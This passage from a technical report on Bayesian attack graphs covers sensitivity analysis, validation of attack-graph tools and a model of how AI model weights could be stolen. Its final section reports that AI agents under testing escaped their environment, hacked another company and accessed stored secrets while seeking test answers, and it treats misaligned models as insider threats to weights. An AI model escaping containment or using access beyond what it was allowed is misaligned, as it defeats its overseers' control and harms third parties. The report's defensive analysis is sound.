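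The best-route objective can mislead when the attacker can try many routes. It rates ten independent routes, each with an illustrative success probability of 0.3, as safer than a single route with probability 0.4. But an attacker who tries all ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97. The shortest-route formulation also can't represent an exploit that requires two uncertain privileges, because a route passes through only one of them. An analyst could use it to find a few promising plans, then compare those plans using the full Bayesian calculation.

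Robust optimisation allows for uncertainty about how well the controls work by choosing the plan with the best worst case. If one control is expected to let through 20% of attacks but might let through 60%, and another is expected to let through 30% and at most 35%, the robust choice is the second. When each control has its own range, the programme above can be solved using only the pessimistic end of each range. This may be too cautious, since the controls are unlikely to all perform at their worst at once.

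### Language models and unknown costs

Malacaria and Zhang also asked large language models to choose controls within a budget, using seven attack graphs with 6 to 30 nodes. When the prompt described the graph's structure, the models often produced near-optimal plans. Their ratings of other plans were less reliable. Labelling a poor plan "optimal" greatly improved its rating, and the models did not always rank near-optimal plans highly. The models could also write programs that solved the problem correctly, but these scaled poorly. An administrator could therefore use a language model to propose plans, but should check them with an optimisation program.

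All these methods require the cost of each control, which administrators may not know. Podder and colleagues point out that even a small software update may require retraining users. Their tool searches for changes that block every attack path while preserving the connections the organisation needs. It offers several plans, none of which contains all the changes in another, and the administrator chooses the one that would be easiest to carry out.

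Showing the trade-offs can be useful even when the controls barely differ in their effect on the attacker's chance of success. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) combines variable elimination with a search over countermeasures for the BlackEnergy attack on Ukraine's power grid. Across 10,000 trials, the best trade-offs had similar probabilities of a successful attack. The top-performing plan had a probability of 0.149 but still involved a clear trade-off between exposure, impact and system availability.

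### Sequential defence policies

An organisation pays for a fixed set of controls whether or not anyone attacks. A sequential policy specifies which action to take as the evidence changes, so defenders can save disruptive measures for when they need them. Miehling and colleagues treat the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the defender acts without seeing the network's true state. In its standard form, the best policy satisfies

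V(b) = min over u of [c(b, u) + γ × Σ P(y | b, u) × V(b′)].

Here b gives the current probability of each possible network state, u is an action, and c(b, u) is its expected immediate cost, including damage by the attacker. The sum runs over the alerts y that might arrive next, b′ is the updated set of probabilities, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. V(b) is the lowest expected total cost from now on.

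In an illustrative example, disconnecting a server costs 10 units a day and an intruder on it causes 50 units of damage a day. A defender who considers only that day's damage should disconnect the server when its probability of compromise exceeds 10 / 50 = 0.2. If the intruder also has a 0.1 chance each day of reaching a database worth 500 units, the intruder's expected damage rises to 100 units a day and the threshold falls to 0.1. An alert that raises the server's probability of compromise to 0.14 would then justify disconnection. A full policy would also account for the option of waiting for another alert.

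Exact solutions, like exact tracking, are practical only for small networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes an alternative by Nguyen and colleagues (2017), who model attack and defence as a multi-stage game on a Bayesian attack graph. Their defender tracks the attacker with a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible network states and reweights them as observations arrive. The defender then chooses countermeasures using rules of thumb. This method can handle uncertainty without listing every state, but it does not guarantee the best policy.

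### What can mislead the choice

Adding up losses over all nodes can count the same damage twice. In the four-node example, suppose the only real damage is a loss of 600 when the attacker gains full control, A. Patching the secure shell service is then worth 600 × 0.219 = 132, and patching the file transfer program 600 × 0.116 = 70. If the analyst also assigns a loss of 600 to B and C because they lead to A, the patches appear to be worth 426 and 427 respectively. The secure shell patch no longer looks better, although it prevents almost twice as much damage.

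An intermediate node should have its own loss only if its compromise causes separate harm, such as the theft of email from a mail server. Analysts don't need to add artificial losses to justify protecting important intermediate nodes. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) analyses two robotic systems and a company's virtual network, and treats targets that lead to other targets as intermediate nodes. The best defence still often protects some of these nodes, because doing so prevents later attacks.

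The effect of a control is usually a guess. Malacaria and Zhang state that this effect is "not empirically observable", so nobody can directly check their optimal plans against real outcomes. They also assume that controls work independently. If two malware scanners each miss 20% of attacks, then in their model, 4% get past both, but scanners that rely on the same list of known malware could both miss the same 20%.

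Almohri and colleagues estimate a product's effect by averaging its scores for accuracy and ease of deployment, then multiplying the attacker's chance of success by that average. Since better products score higher, this method, taken literally, implies that a better product lets more attacks through. An analyst should instead multiply by the estimated fraction of attacks that the product fails to stop, and include the burden of running the product in its cost.

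Outside attackers, like the dishonest insider described earlier, may also change their plans in response to a control. Consider two routes with illustrative success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, where past attackers chose the easier route 90% of the time. If that split stayed the same, a control that halves the success rate on the easier route would reduce the overall probability from 0.78 to 0.42. But an attacker who notices the control will take the other route and succeed with probability 0.6. The noisy-OR rule avoids this error by assuming that the attacker tries both routes, provided that the exploit probabilities don't already include the attacker's preferences.

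*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models attackers who change their plans during an attack. The defender divides a fixed amount of protection among the controls. The amount is limited because too much protection would also obstruct legitimate users. The attacker chooses which control to attack next based on how many attempts on each have failed, and gains more by succeeding sooner. According to the paper, assuming that the attacker follows a simple rule of thumb can be "highly detrimental" to the defender.

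## How far can the computed probabilities be trusted?

Even an exact calculation can give a misleading probability, because analysts estimate most of the inputs roughly and the graph may lack real attack routes. Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on uncertain inputs. Researchers can find out whether the result is right only by comparing predictions with actual attacks, which they have seldom done. In one large exercise, attackers compromised a larger share of the machines that an attack graph had ruled out than of those it had marked as vulnerable.

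### How much each input matters

The simplest form of sensitivity analysis is to change one input at a time and recalculate the target's probability. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021), in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, show that two calculations per input are enough. If A is the target and B is a leaf, such as the coin toss for one exploit, then

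P(A) = P(A | B false) + P(B) × [P(A | B true) − P(A | B false)].

The difference in square brackets is the importance of the step: the target's probability when the step surely succeeds, minus its probability when the step surely fails. The formula describes a straight line, so raising P(B) by 0.1 raises P(A) by a tenth of the importance. These are the values for the file transfer server in the four-node example:

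| Input | Current probability | Full control (A) if true | Full control (A) if false | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remote attacker is present | 0.70 | 0.866 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Exploit from D to B | 0.85 | 0.627 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
| Exploit from D to C | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.387 | 0.313 |
| Exploit from B to A | 0.65 | 0.669 | 0.490 | 0.179 |
| Exploit from C to A | 1.00 | 0.606 | 0.387 | 0.219 |

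The guessed probability that anyone attacks affects the computed probability of compromise far more than the probability of any single exploit does. The benefit of removing an exploit is its importance multiplied by its current probability. For the exploit from D to C, this is 0.313 × 0.70 = 0.219, the same as the benefit of the secure shell patch in the previous section.

The method works for leaves because nothing in the graph causes them. For a node with parents, the same subtraction combines the node's causal effect with the evidence its state gives about its causes. The probability of A is 0.895 if B is true and 0.18 if B is false, a difference of 0.71. Most of this difference arises because observing that B is true proves that an attacker is present. The exploit that leads to B has an importance of only 0.137.

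Matthews and colleagues applied the method to the company network with a web server, workstations and a database server. The flaw in the database server had an importance of 0.78, a visit by staff to a malicious website 0.44, and the firewall rule that lets workstations contact the database 0.35. The rule that lets the web server contact the database had an importance of only 0.02. The lowest value, 0.008, was for the rule that lets workstations contact the web server. This value may be only sampling error, since an attacker can contact that server directly from the internet. With 10,000 random draws for each of the two calculations, the typical error in the difference between them is about 0.007.

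An older method gives an input a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely, and measures how widely the target's probability spreads. Matthews and colleagues found that both methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance. The rankings agree because the target's probability follows a straight line as an input varies, so if the input can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the target's probability spreads over an interval exactly as wide as the input's importance.

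But an administrator knows some inputs better than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the database exploit's probability is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the chance of a visit to a malicious website is between 0.3 and 0.9. The first uncertainty can change the result by up to 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the second by up to 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.26, so better data on staff behaviour would help more, even though the website input has lower importance.

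Changing one input at a time can also make a critical step look irrelevant. If two routes to a target are both certain to work, every step on them has an importance of 0, because blocking one route leaves the other open.

### How errors combine

Suppose an attacker needs five exploits in a row, and the analyst knows only that each succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 (illustrative numbers). The probability that the target is compromised then lies between 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 and 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so a factor of 2 uncertainty in each input becomes a factor of 32 in the result. An analyst who set every step to 0.45 and varied one at a time over the same range would see results only between 0.012 and 0.025.

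The problem remains when the attacker has alternative routes, though it is harder to see. If any one of the five exploits is enough, the attacker succeeds with a probability between 0.83 and 0.99. The probability that the target stays safe therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.17, a range that spans a factor of 16.

The extreme results for the chain require all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the true values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.6, the middle 90% of results run from about 0.008 to 0.034, a factor of about 4. If all five exploits share one unknown value in that range, the middle 90% run from 0.003 to 0.069, a factor of 22. The second case is more realistic when every input comes from the same CVSS conversion rule, because a rule that sets probabilities too high will inflate all of them.

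To see this spread, the analyst has to choose a set of inputs, calculate the target's probability, and repeat both steps with new inputs. A program that instead draws new inputs for each simulated attack and counts the successes will report only an average, 0.018 for the independent case, which doesn't show the uncertainty.

### Intervals and credal networks

A distribution over an input is also a guess, and an analyst who can't justify one may prefer to give only the lowest and highest plausible values. *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) describes a credal network as a set of Bayesian networks that share one graph but have different parameters. Each node has a set of possible distributions for every combination of its parents' values. *Interval Estimation for Conditional Failure Rates of Transmission Lines with Limited Samples* (2016), which applies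 the idea to power lines, gives the example of an event with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, whose opposite therefore has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The calculation needs only the extreme points of each set, because the lowest and highest answers occur at some combination of them.

In a monotonic attack graph without evidence, the target's probability is lowest when every exploit's probability is set to its lowest value, and highest when every exploit's probability is set to its highest. This is because making one more exploit succeed can open a route to the target but never close one, so no exploit has negative importance. If each input can vary separately, the analyst needs only two calculations to find the target's range, whatever the size of the graph.

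In the four-node example, suppose the exploit probabilities have illustrative intervals of 0.6 to 0.9 for D to B, 0.4 to 0.8 for D to C, and 0.5 to 0.8 for B to A. With the other inputs fixed, the probability of full control is at least 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.4)] = 0.41 and at most 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.8)] = 0.66.

This shortcut can fail for posterior probabilities. Suppose investigators confirm that the attacker has full control and want to know whether the attacker exploited the secure shell flaw, C. A higher probability for the exploit that leads to C makes C more likely, but higher probabilities on the route through B make C less likely, because B then explains the loss of the server better. The two ways of choosing the inputs give different ranges:

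| Inputs | Lowest probability of C | Highest probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| All low, then all high | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Every combination of low and high | 0.48 | 0.93 |

A credal network with evidence can be much harder to solve than an ordinary Bayesian network, because the number of endpoint combinations to check doubles with each added interval, from eight for three intervals to about a million for twenty.

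*Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures* compares credal networks with evidential networks in a case study of a security vulnerability assessment. Evidential networks use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets experts leave part of their belief uncommitted. For example, an expert who assigns 0.3 to success and 0.5 to failure, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, has in effect given success a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The paper reports informative results from both methods despite very imprecise inputs. However, a narrow output interval is only as reliable as the experts' input intervals, and people often choose intervals that are too narrow.

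Analysts may also be unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph at all, because the connection or vulnerability behind it may not exist. One cause can affect many arrows, so these uncertainties should not be treated as independent. *An Approach to Incorporating Uncertainty in Network Security Analysis* therefore describes each arrow with a logical expression made of independent true-or-false variables. Two arrows that depend on the same firewall setting can share a variable.

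### Does the ranking survive?

Errors in the inputs matter less if they leave the ranking of repairs unchanged. In Singhal and Ou's version of the company network, an attacker can reach the database server with probability 0.47. Patching the web server lowers this only to 0.43, while patching the workstations lowers it to 0.12. Blocking connections from the workstations to the database server also lowers it to 0.12, but leaves the workstations open to attack.

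An analyst can calculate how far off an input must be to change which of the two patches is better. Let w be the probability that the exploit against the web server works, which Singhal and Ou set at 0.2. If the workstations are patched, the attacker must go through the web server and reaches the database with probability w × 0.6. If the web server is patched instead, the attacker must trick an employee (0.8), exploit the browser (0.9) and then exploit the database (0.6), and the probability of all three is about 0.43. Patching the workstations is better as long as w is below 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

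The four conversion rules compared earlier gave this web server flaw probabilities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.49 and 0.76. Only the last, which comes from dividing the base score by ten, would reverse the order of the two patches. The administrator can therefore be fairly confident about patching the workstations first, even though the estimate of 0.47 may be far off. The database exploit has the highest importance of all the inputs, but its probability of 0.6 multiplies both results, so it doesn't affect which patch is better.

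Aguessy and colleagues' ranking of machines also stayed mostly the same when they changed their model's settings. But such tests vary only the numbers in the graph, so they can't show when the best repair would be to close an attack route that is missing from it.

### Predictions compared with attacks

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of an exercise. Two teams, one of defence researchers and one of specialists from the Swedish armed forces, spent two days in November 2012 searching for secret keys in the networks of eight fictitious organisations. The networks contained 199 virtual machines. The teams used only publicly available tools and exploits. MulVAL received the networks' configuration and the findings of a commercial vulnerability scanner, and predicted on which machines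 an outsider could gain full control:

| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 8% of the machines that MulVAL predicted they could take over and 29% of those it predicted they could not. Sommestad and Sandström found two reasons why MulVAL missed 34 of the machines that were taken over. The scanner had failed to report the flaw that the attackers used on each of them. When the missing flaws were added by hand, MulVAL still missed 27 of the 34, because it assumed that a remote exploit gives only an ordinary user's privileges, while these exploits gave the attackers full control at once. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. It also predicted all 40 when any level of access counted as a success, but then it predicted that the attackers could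 take over most of the machines they had failed to take.

The exercise tested predictions of what is possible, not probabilities, but its results can also be used to assess a Bayesian attack graph. One common way to score probabilities is to average, over all the machines, the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the attacker succeeds and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Giving every machine the overall success rate, 40 / 199 = 0.20, scores 0.16, although nobody would have known that rate in advance. A Bayesian version of MulVAL's graph, without leak probabilities, would have to give the 119 "impossible" machines a probability of 0. The attacker succeeded on 34 of them, which alone would add 34 / 199 = 0.17 to the score. Better exploit probabilities therefore could not have made the graph beat the constant guess, even if they had produced perfect predictions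 for the other 80 machines. To match the results, the leak probability for the "impossible" machines would have had to be about 0.29.

The 74 machines that MulVAL predicted would be compromised but were not are weaker evidence against it. A machine that survives two days may still be open to attack, and the teams rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. The results also provide less evidence than 199 independent cases would, because the attackers took over 24 machines through a single Windows flaw.

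Sommestad and Sandström expect similar tools to have similar problems. This is most plausible for problems caused by the scanner, which supplies facts to any tool that builds its graph from known flaws. They cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. If a scanner finds each flaw independently with probability 0.5, it will find all three flaws in a three-step path only one time in eight. The mistake about privileges is in MulVAL's rules, and its developers could correct it.

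They believed their test was the first to compare an attack graph tool with observed attacks. The closest earlier study they found was by Zhang and colleagues (2011), who ran MulVAL repeatedly on seven servers and could explain each change in its results by a change in the servers. This was a good check on the program's logic, but the study included no attacks on the servers.

Other researchers compare a model with expert opinion instead. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* uses a Turing test to evaluate a probabilistic modelling language on a generic model of an industrial control system. In such a test, judges try to tell the tool's assessments from those of human experts. A tool that passes is as convincing as the experts, which is useful if it is meant to replace an expensive consultant. It could still share the experts' mistakes, because the test doesn't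 require either to predict an actual attack.

### The shortage of real data

An independent researcher would find it hard to repeat such tests on working networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues found no public attack graphs from real systems in 2016, and most of the public data that has accumulated since then is of other kinds. Agiollo and colleagues' 2026 review lists many datasets, including recordings from security competitions and collections of network traffic made for testing intrusion detection. Researchers can reconstruct an attack from such records, but a graph built from an attack's own alerts can't be used to forecast that attack.

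A proper test needs the network's configuration from before the attack, the probabilities calculated from it, and a record of which machines attackers tried and failed to take. Companies have good reason not to publish the configuration, because intruders could use an accurate attack graph of a working network to plan an attack. Even a company that tests its predictions privately will see few serious intrusions, so it can learn little about targets with a probability of 0.01 or less. If the model gives 100 independent targets a probability of 0.01 each, the company will see no successful attacks about 37% of the time if the model is right, and about 61% of the time if the true probability is half as high.

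### What cyber ranges can measure

A cyber range is a network built for practice attacks. Researchers know its configuration and can record every attempt, including failures, so it could be used both to test whole graphs and to measure success rates for single steps. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) examines three influences on such attacks: protection against running code from data memory, the attacker's access, and the availability of exploits for flaws of high or medium severity. A cyber defence exercise fixed the other relevant variables. This design suits a Bayesian attack graph because each combination of the three influences could become a row in a conditional probability table. However, the probabilities would apply only to networks that resemble the exercise in the variables it fixed.

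Researchers also use ranges to test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has a simulated attack of 32 steps. The share of runs that complete such an attack is little help in estimating the probability that any single step succeeds. If a system completes 30% of its runs (an illustrative figure), each step might succeed with probability 0.963, since 0.963³² is about 0.3, or 31 steps might be certain to succeed and one might succeed with probability 0.3. On another network that requires five of the same steps, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.83 in the first case. In the second, the probability would be 0.3 if the difficult step was among the five, and 1 if it wasn't.

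The average number of completed steps has a similar weakness. A system that always stops after step 16 has the same average as one that completes all 32 steps in half of its runs and none in the rest, but only the second ever reaches the target.

Researchers can learn more by recording how many runs reach each step and how many get past it. The later steps will have the least data. If only three of ten runs reach step 20 and all three pass it, the step's true success rate could still be as low as 37%, since three successes in a row would have a 5% chance at that rate. Those three runs may also be unrepresentative if success at earlier steps is a sign of skill. If none of the ten runs completes the whole attack, the true completion rate could be as high as 26% by the same 5% standard.

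Success rates measured on a cyber range can be too high or too low for a live network. In the Swedish exercise, the simulated users helped the attackers by clicking every link and opening every attachment, as did machines that had not been updated for a decade. The networks also lacked the custom programs and large business systems that real companies use. But the attackers had only two days and no secret exploits, so a group with more time and better tools might have succeeded more often.

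Defenders who respond to alerts could make an even larger difference. If, for example, they have a 10% chance of stopping the attacker at each step, an attacker whose exploits always work will complete 32 steps with probability 0.9³², or about 0.03. On a range without active defenders, the same attacker would complete all 32 steps every time.

Comparisons of attack success rates on a cyber range may apply to live networks more reliably than the rates themselves. Researchers could run the same attack step with and without a security control and measure the difference. That measurement would replace one of the least certain inputs an analyst uses to choose controls. If the control lowers the step's success rate from 0.4 to 0.2, they would need about 80 independent attempts under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

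## What do these models say about paths to stored model weights?

To steal model weights stored on an AI developer's own machines, a thief has to gain read access to them and then move a copy off those machines. There are many ways to gain access, but the thief has to move a copy out in every case. A Bayesian attack graph therefore supports strict limits on outgoing data even when its probabilities are rough. It can't give a reliable probability of theft, because there is very little data on how often such attacks succeed.

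### What the weights are and where copies sit

Weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing a model's knowledge. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). To use stolen weights, a thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights. Once the thief is running the model on other machines, the developer can no longer monitor its use, ban accounts or enforce safeguards.

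A model has to run somewhere, so its developer can't keep the only copy of the weights locked away. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Copies may therefore be in long-term storage, on training clusters and on the machines that answer users' requests.

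### RAND's attack categories and attacker tiers

RAND drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts to compile 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, in nine categories. The last column of the table shows where each category fits in the small graph constructed below:

| RAND category | Example | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that lacks a patch | Intrusion |
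| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee out of a password | Intrusion |
| Undermining access control | A flaw in the login system | Intrusion |
| Bypassing the main security system | A less secure copy of the data | Left out |
| AI-specific attacks | A flaw in machine-learning software | Intrusion, in part |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping | Left out |
| Unauthorised physical access | A break-in | Left out |
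| Supply chain attacks | A vendor with access to information | Supplier |
| Human intelligence | Bribery or extortion | Insider |

RAND also defines five tiers of attacker and five matching security levels. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers in the same tier, although for the top level RAND says only that this "could plausibly be claimed". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, keep the same tiers:

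| Tier | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, for months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists with state resources, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

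Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign usually chains several methods. An attack graph can represent such a chain, but no one appears to have published a Bayesian attack graph of weight theft.

RAND's experts scored how feasible each method is for each tier, from 1 to 5. Dividing these scores by five would not give the probabilities needed on the arrows, because each score combines the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to use it and the attacker's willingness to try. Each score also includes the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks that the method requires, so multiplying scores along a chain would count the same difficulties more than once. The experts assumed that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, unless the method is aimed at a specific defence.

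### A small graph of weight theft

All the probabilities in the following graph are illustrative. An attacker can gain read access to the weights in three ways:

- An outside attacker enters the office network (0.5), moves to the engineering systems (0.3) and gains access to the weight storage (0.2). The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- An insider misuses approved access (0.01).
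- An attacker gets in through a supplier (0.02).

Read access is an OR node, so its probability is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.059. Theft is an AND node that requires both read access and successful removal of the data. Removal succeeds with probability 0.5, so the probability of theft is 0.059 × 0.5 = 0.029.

| Change to the defences | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 0.029 |
| Halve the chance of removal | 0.015 |
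| Halve the chance of completing the intrusion chain | 0.022 |
| Stop intrusion completely | 0.015 |
| Stop insiders completely | 0.025 |
| Stop supplier attacks completely | 0.020 |

Halving the chance of removal helps as much as stopping every network intrusion, because removal is a step on every path and its probability multiplies the whole result. Controls on intrusion do not affect the insider and supplier routes.

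Defenders can also restrict the removal step, because weights are large. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. Copying one terabyte takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, 12 days at a megabyte per second and more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second. Slower copying gives defenders more time to react. If, for illustration, they have a 10% chance of noticing the transfer each day, the probability that a thief completes a 12-day transfer unnoticed is 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

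The same control would do little to protect what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, such as a better training method, because an employee can sometimes explain one in a few sentences. If removal were certain to succeed, the probability of theft in this graph would be 0.059, twice as high as for the weights. A stolen insight is less immediately useful than a stolen model, because the thief still needs the computing power and staff to apply it, but it could improve several generations of models.

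### Developers' security standards

Developers have begun to limit outgoing data. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls it had adopted under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. They include two-person authorisation for access to weights, restrictions on which programs can run on staff computers, and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. In the illustrative graph, two-person authorisation mainly affects the insider route, program restrictions mainly affect intrusion, and the limit on outgoing data affects all three routes.

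RAND includes hardware-enforced limits from SL4 upwards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for a cross-industry task force, goes further by proposing a network with no outside connections, containing separate "weight enclaves" for machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only approved, signed code. A physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if other defences fail.

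Under the draft, any transfer too large for the bandwidth-limited connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. An analyst would need to add theft of those media to the graph as a separate route, since the bandwidth limit would have no effect on it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft describes a goal and not any company's current security.

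### A highly capable attacker

The figure of 0.029 applies to one kind of attacker. For a highly capable one, suppose the three intrusion steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and removal succeeds with probability 0.9. The intrusion chain then has a probability of 0.504. With the insider and supplier routes unchanged, the probability of theft is

[1 − 0.496 × 0.99 × 0.98] × 0.9 = 0.47.

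Halving the chance of removal lowers this to 0.23, and halving the chance of completing the intrusion chain lowers it to 0.25. These two results are closer than before because nearly all the risk now comes from intrusion, so the intrusion chain is almost equivalent to a step that every path shares.

Even 0.47 may be too low, because an intelligence service could also bribe employees or compromise suppliers. If the insider route had a probability of 0.1 and the supplier route 0.2, the result would be 0.58. Such an attacker may also have routes that the graph leaves out. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods to be probably infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for at least one of the top two.

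A developer that averaged over attackers could set its security requirements far too low. Suppose 95% of attackers are of the first kind and 5% are highly capable. The average probability of theft is 0.95 × 0.029 + 0.05 × 0.47 = 0.051. A developer that wanted a probability below 0.1 would conclude that its defences were adequate, although a highly capable attacker would succeed almost half the time. Averaging the inputs before solving the graph would give an even lower probability of 0.035.

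The 5% share is also unlikely to stay fixed, because more states may consider a model worth a major operation as it becomes more valuable. A requirement is more useful if it specifies the attacker, as RAND's levels do. For example, a developer could require the probability of theft by an OC4 attacker to stay below 0.05. Anthropic similarly aimed its Level 3 security measures at non-state attackers. The 2025 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, linked stronger security standards to capability thresholds.

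### Conclusions that depend on the numbers

In the graph, the probability of theft is P(read) × r, where P(read) is the probability of read access and r is the chance of removal given read access. Halving r therefore halves the probability of theft, whatever the other probabilities are. Halving the chance of any single route to read access never reduces the probability of theft by more than that, and reduces it by less whenever another route is open.

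Preventing removal isn't always the best use of a developer's next dollar. If the available control lowers the chance of removal only from 0.5 to 0.4, the probability of theft falls to 0.024, whereas halving the probability of the intrusion chain lowers it to 0.022. To choose between the two, the developer needs evidence about how well each control works and what it costs, which the graph's structure can't provide.

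Intrusion's place at the top of the table also depends on the values chosen for the three routes. If the chance of a successful insider were 0.05 instead of 0.01, insiders would become the largest source of risk and the probability of theft would rise to 0.048. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but their agreement doesn't show whether 0.01 or 0.05 is closer to the truth. The figures 0.029 and 0.47 are based only on the guesses used to calculate them. Giving intervals for the inputs would show the uncertainty but wouldn't reduce it.

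### Missing thefts, flaws and copies

Known thefts are too rare to calibrate the graph. RAND cites reports about models from Meta and Mistral, and counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The absence of further cases is weak evidence of safety, because many advanced attacks stay hidden for years. For example, if ten developers operated for three years with no publicly known theft, and only one theft in five became public, we could rule out with 95% confidence only yearly theft probabilities above about 0.47 per developer.

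Unlisted flaws matter in different ways depending on where they are. An unknown way to read the weights raises the probability of theft but leaves removal as a step on every path. An unknown way to take them out does not. The next table gives each kind an illustrative probability of 0.02:

| Unlisted route | Probability of theft | After halving the chance of known removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.015 |
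| Leads to read access | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| Avoids the removal step | 0.049 | 0.034 |

Some ways of extracting stored weights may involve no software flaw. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips lack a defence against attacks that extract data by combining several individually authorised operations. A scanner that looks for vulnerable programs would not flag any of these operations.

A copy held by another company has the same effect as the last row of the table, because the developer's limit on outgoing data doesn't protect it. One such company, the model-hosting firm Fireworks AI, reported in October 2026 that intruders had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. In some cases, the intruders gained access to partly built AI models. An analyst should give each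 group of copies its own removal node and connect two groups to the same node only if the same control protects both.

A rival can also imitate a model without access to its stored weights by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation doesn't produce an exact copy of the weights, but a developer worried about losing its lead would need to consider it separately from the theft graph.

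The supplier route is also too simple. In October 2026 the security company Cathedral entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in software Anthropic uses for sales and staff administration, as reported in Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Cathedral reached salaries and meeting transcripts, but Anthropic says nobody reached the model weights. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident, Cathedral because it sells security services. If Anthropic's account is right, a breach at this kind of supplier should lead to the office network, where the attacker must still complete the second and third intrusion steps. Only suppliers whose products or staff can reach the weights directly belong on the short route.

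### AI agents with internal access

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, fit poorly into a graph that separates outside attackers from employees. They can start inside the developer's network with approved access, and may run in many copies at once. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a form of insider threat. They expect many defences against state attackers to help against such models too, but their draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models.

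An incident in July 2026 showed that attack graphs should include this threat. O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' cyber abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models used a previously unknown flaw, gained further privileges and moved between machines until they reached the internet. They were looking for answers to the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and keys.

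The incident shows that agents can chain several steps from a starting point inside a developer's systems, but it gives no success rate for stealing weights because the agents were not trying to do that. In the illustrative graph, an outside attacker completes the intrusion and removes the data with probability 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. For an agent that starts on the office network, the probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. If it starts on the engineering systems, the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 0.63 with the values for a highly capable attacker. The figures for agents assume that the agent attempts the theft. The analyst still has to estimate how likely that is, and test results from one model may not apply to its successor.

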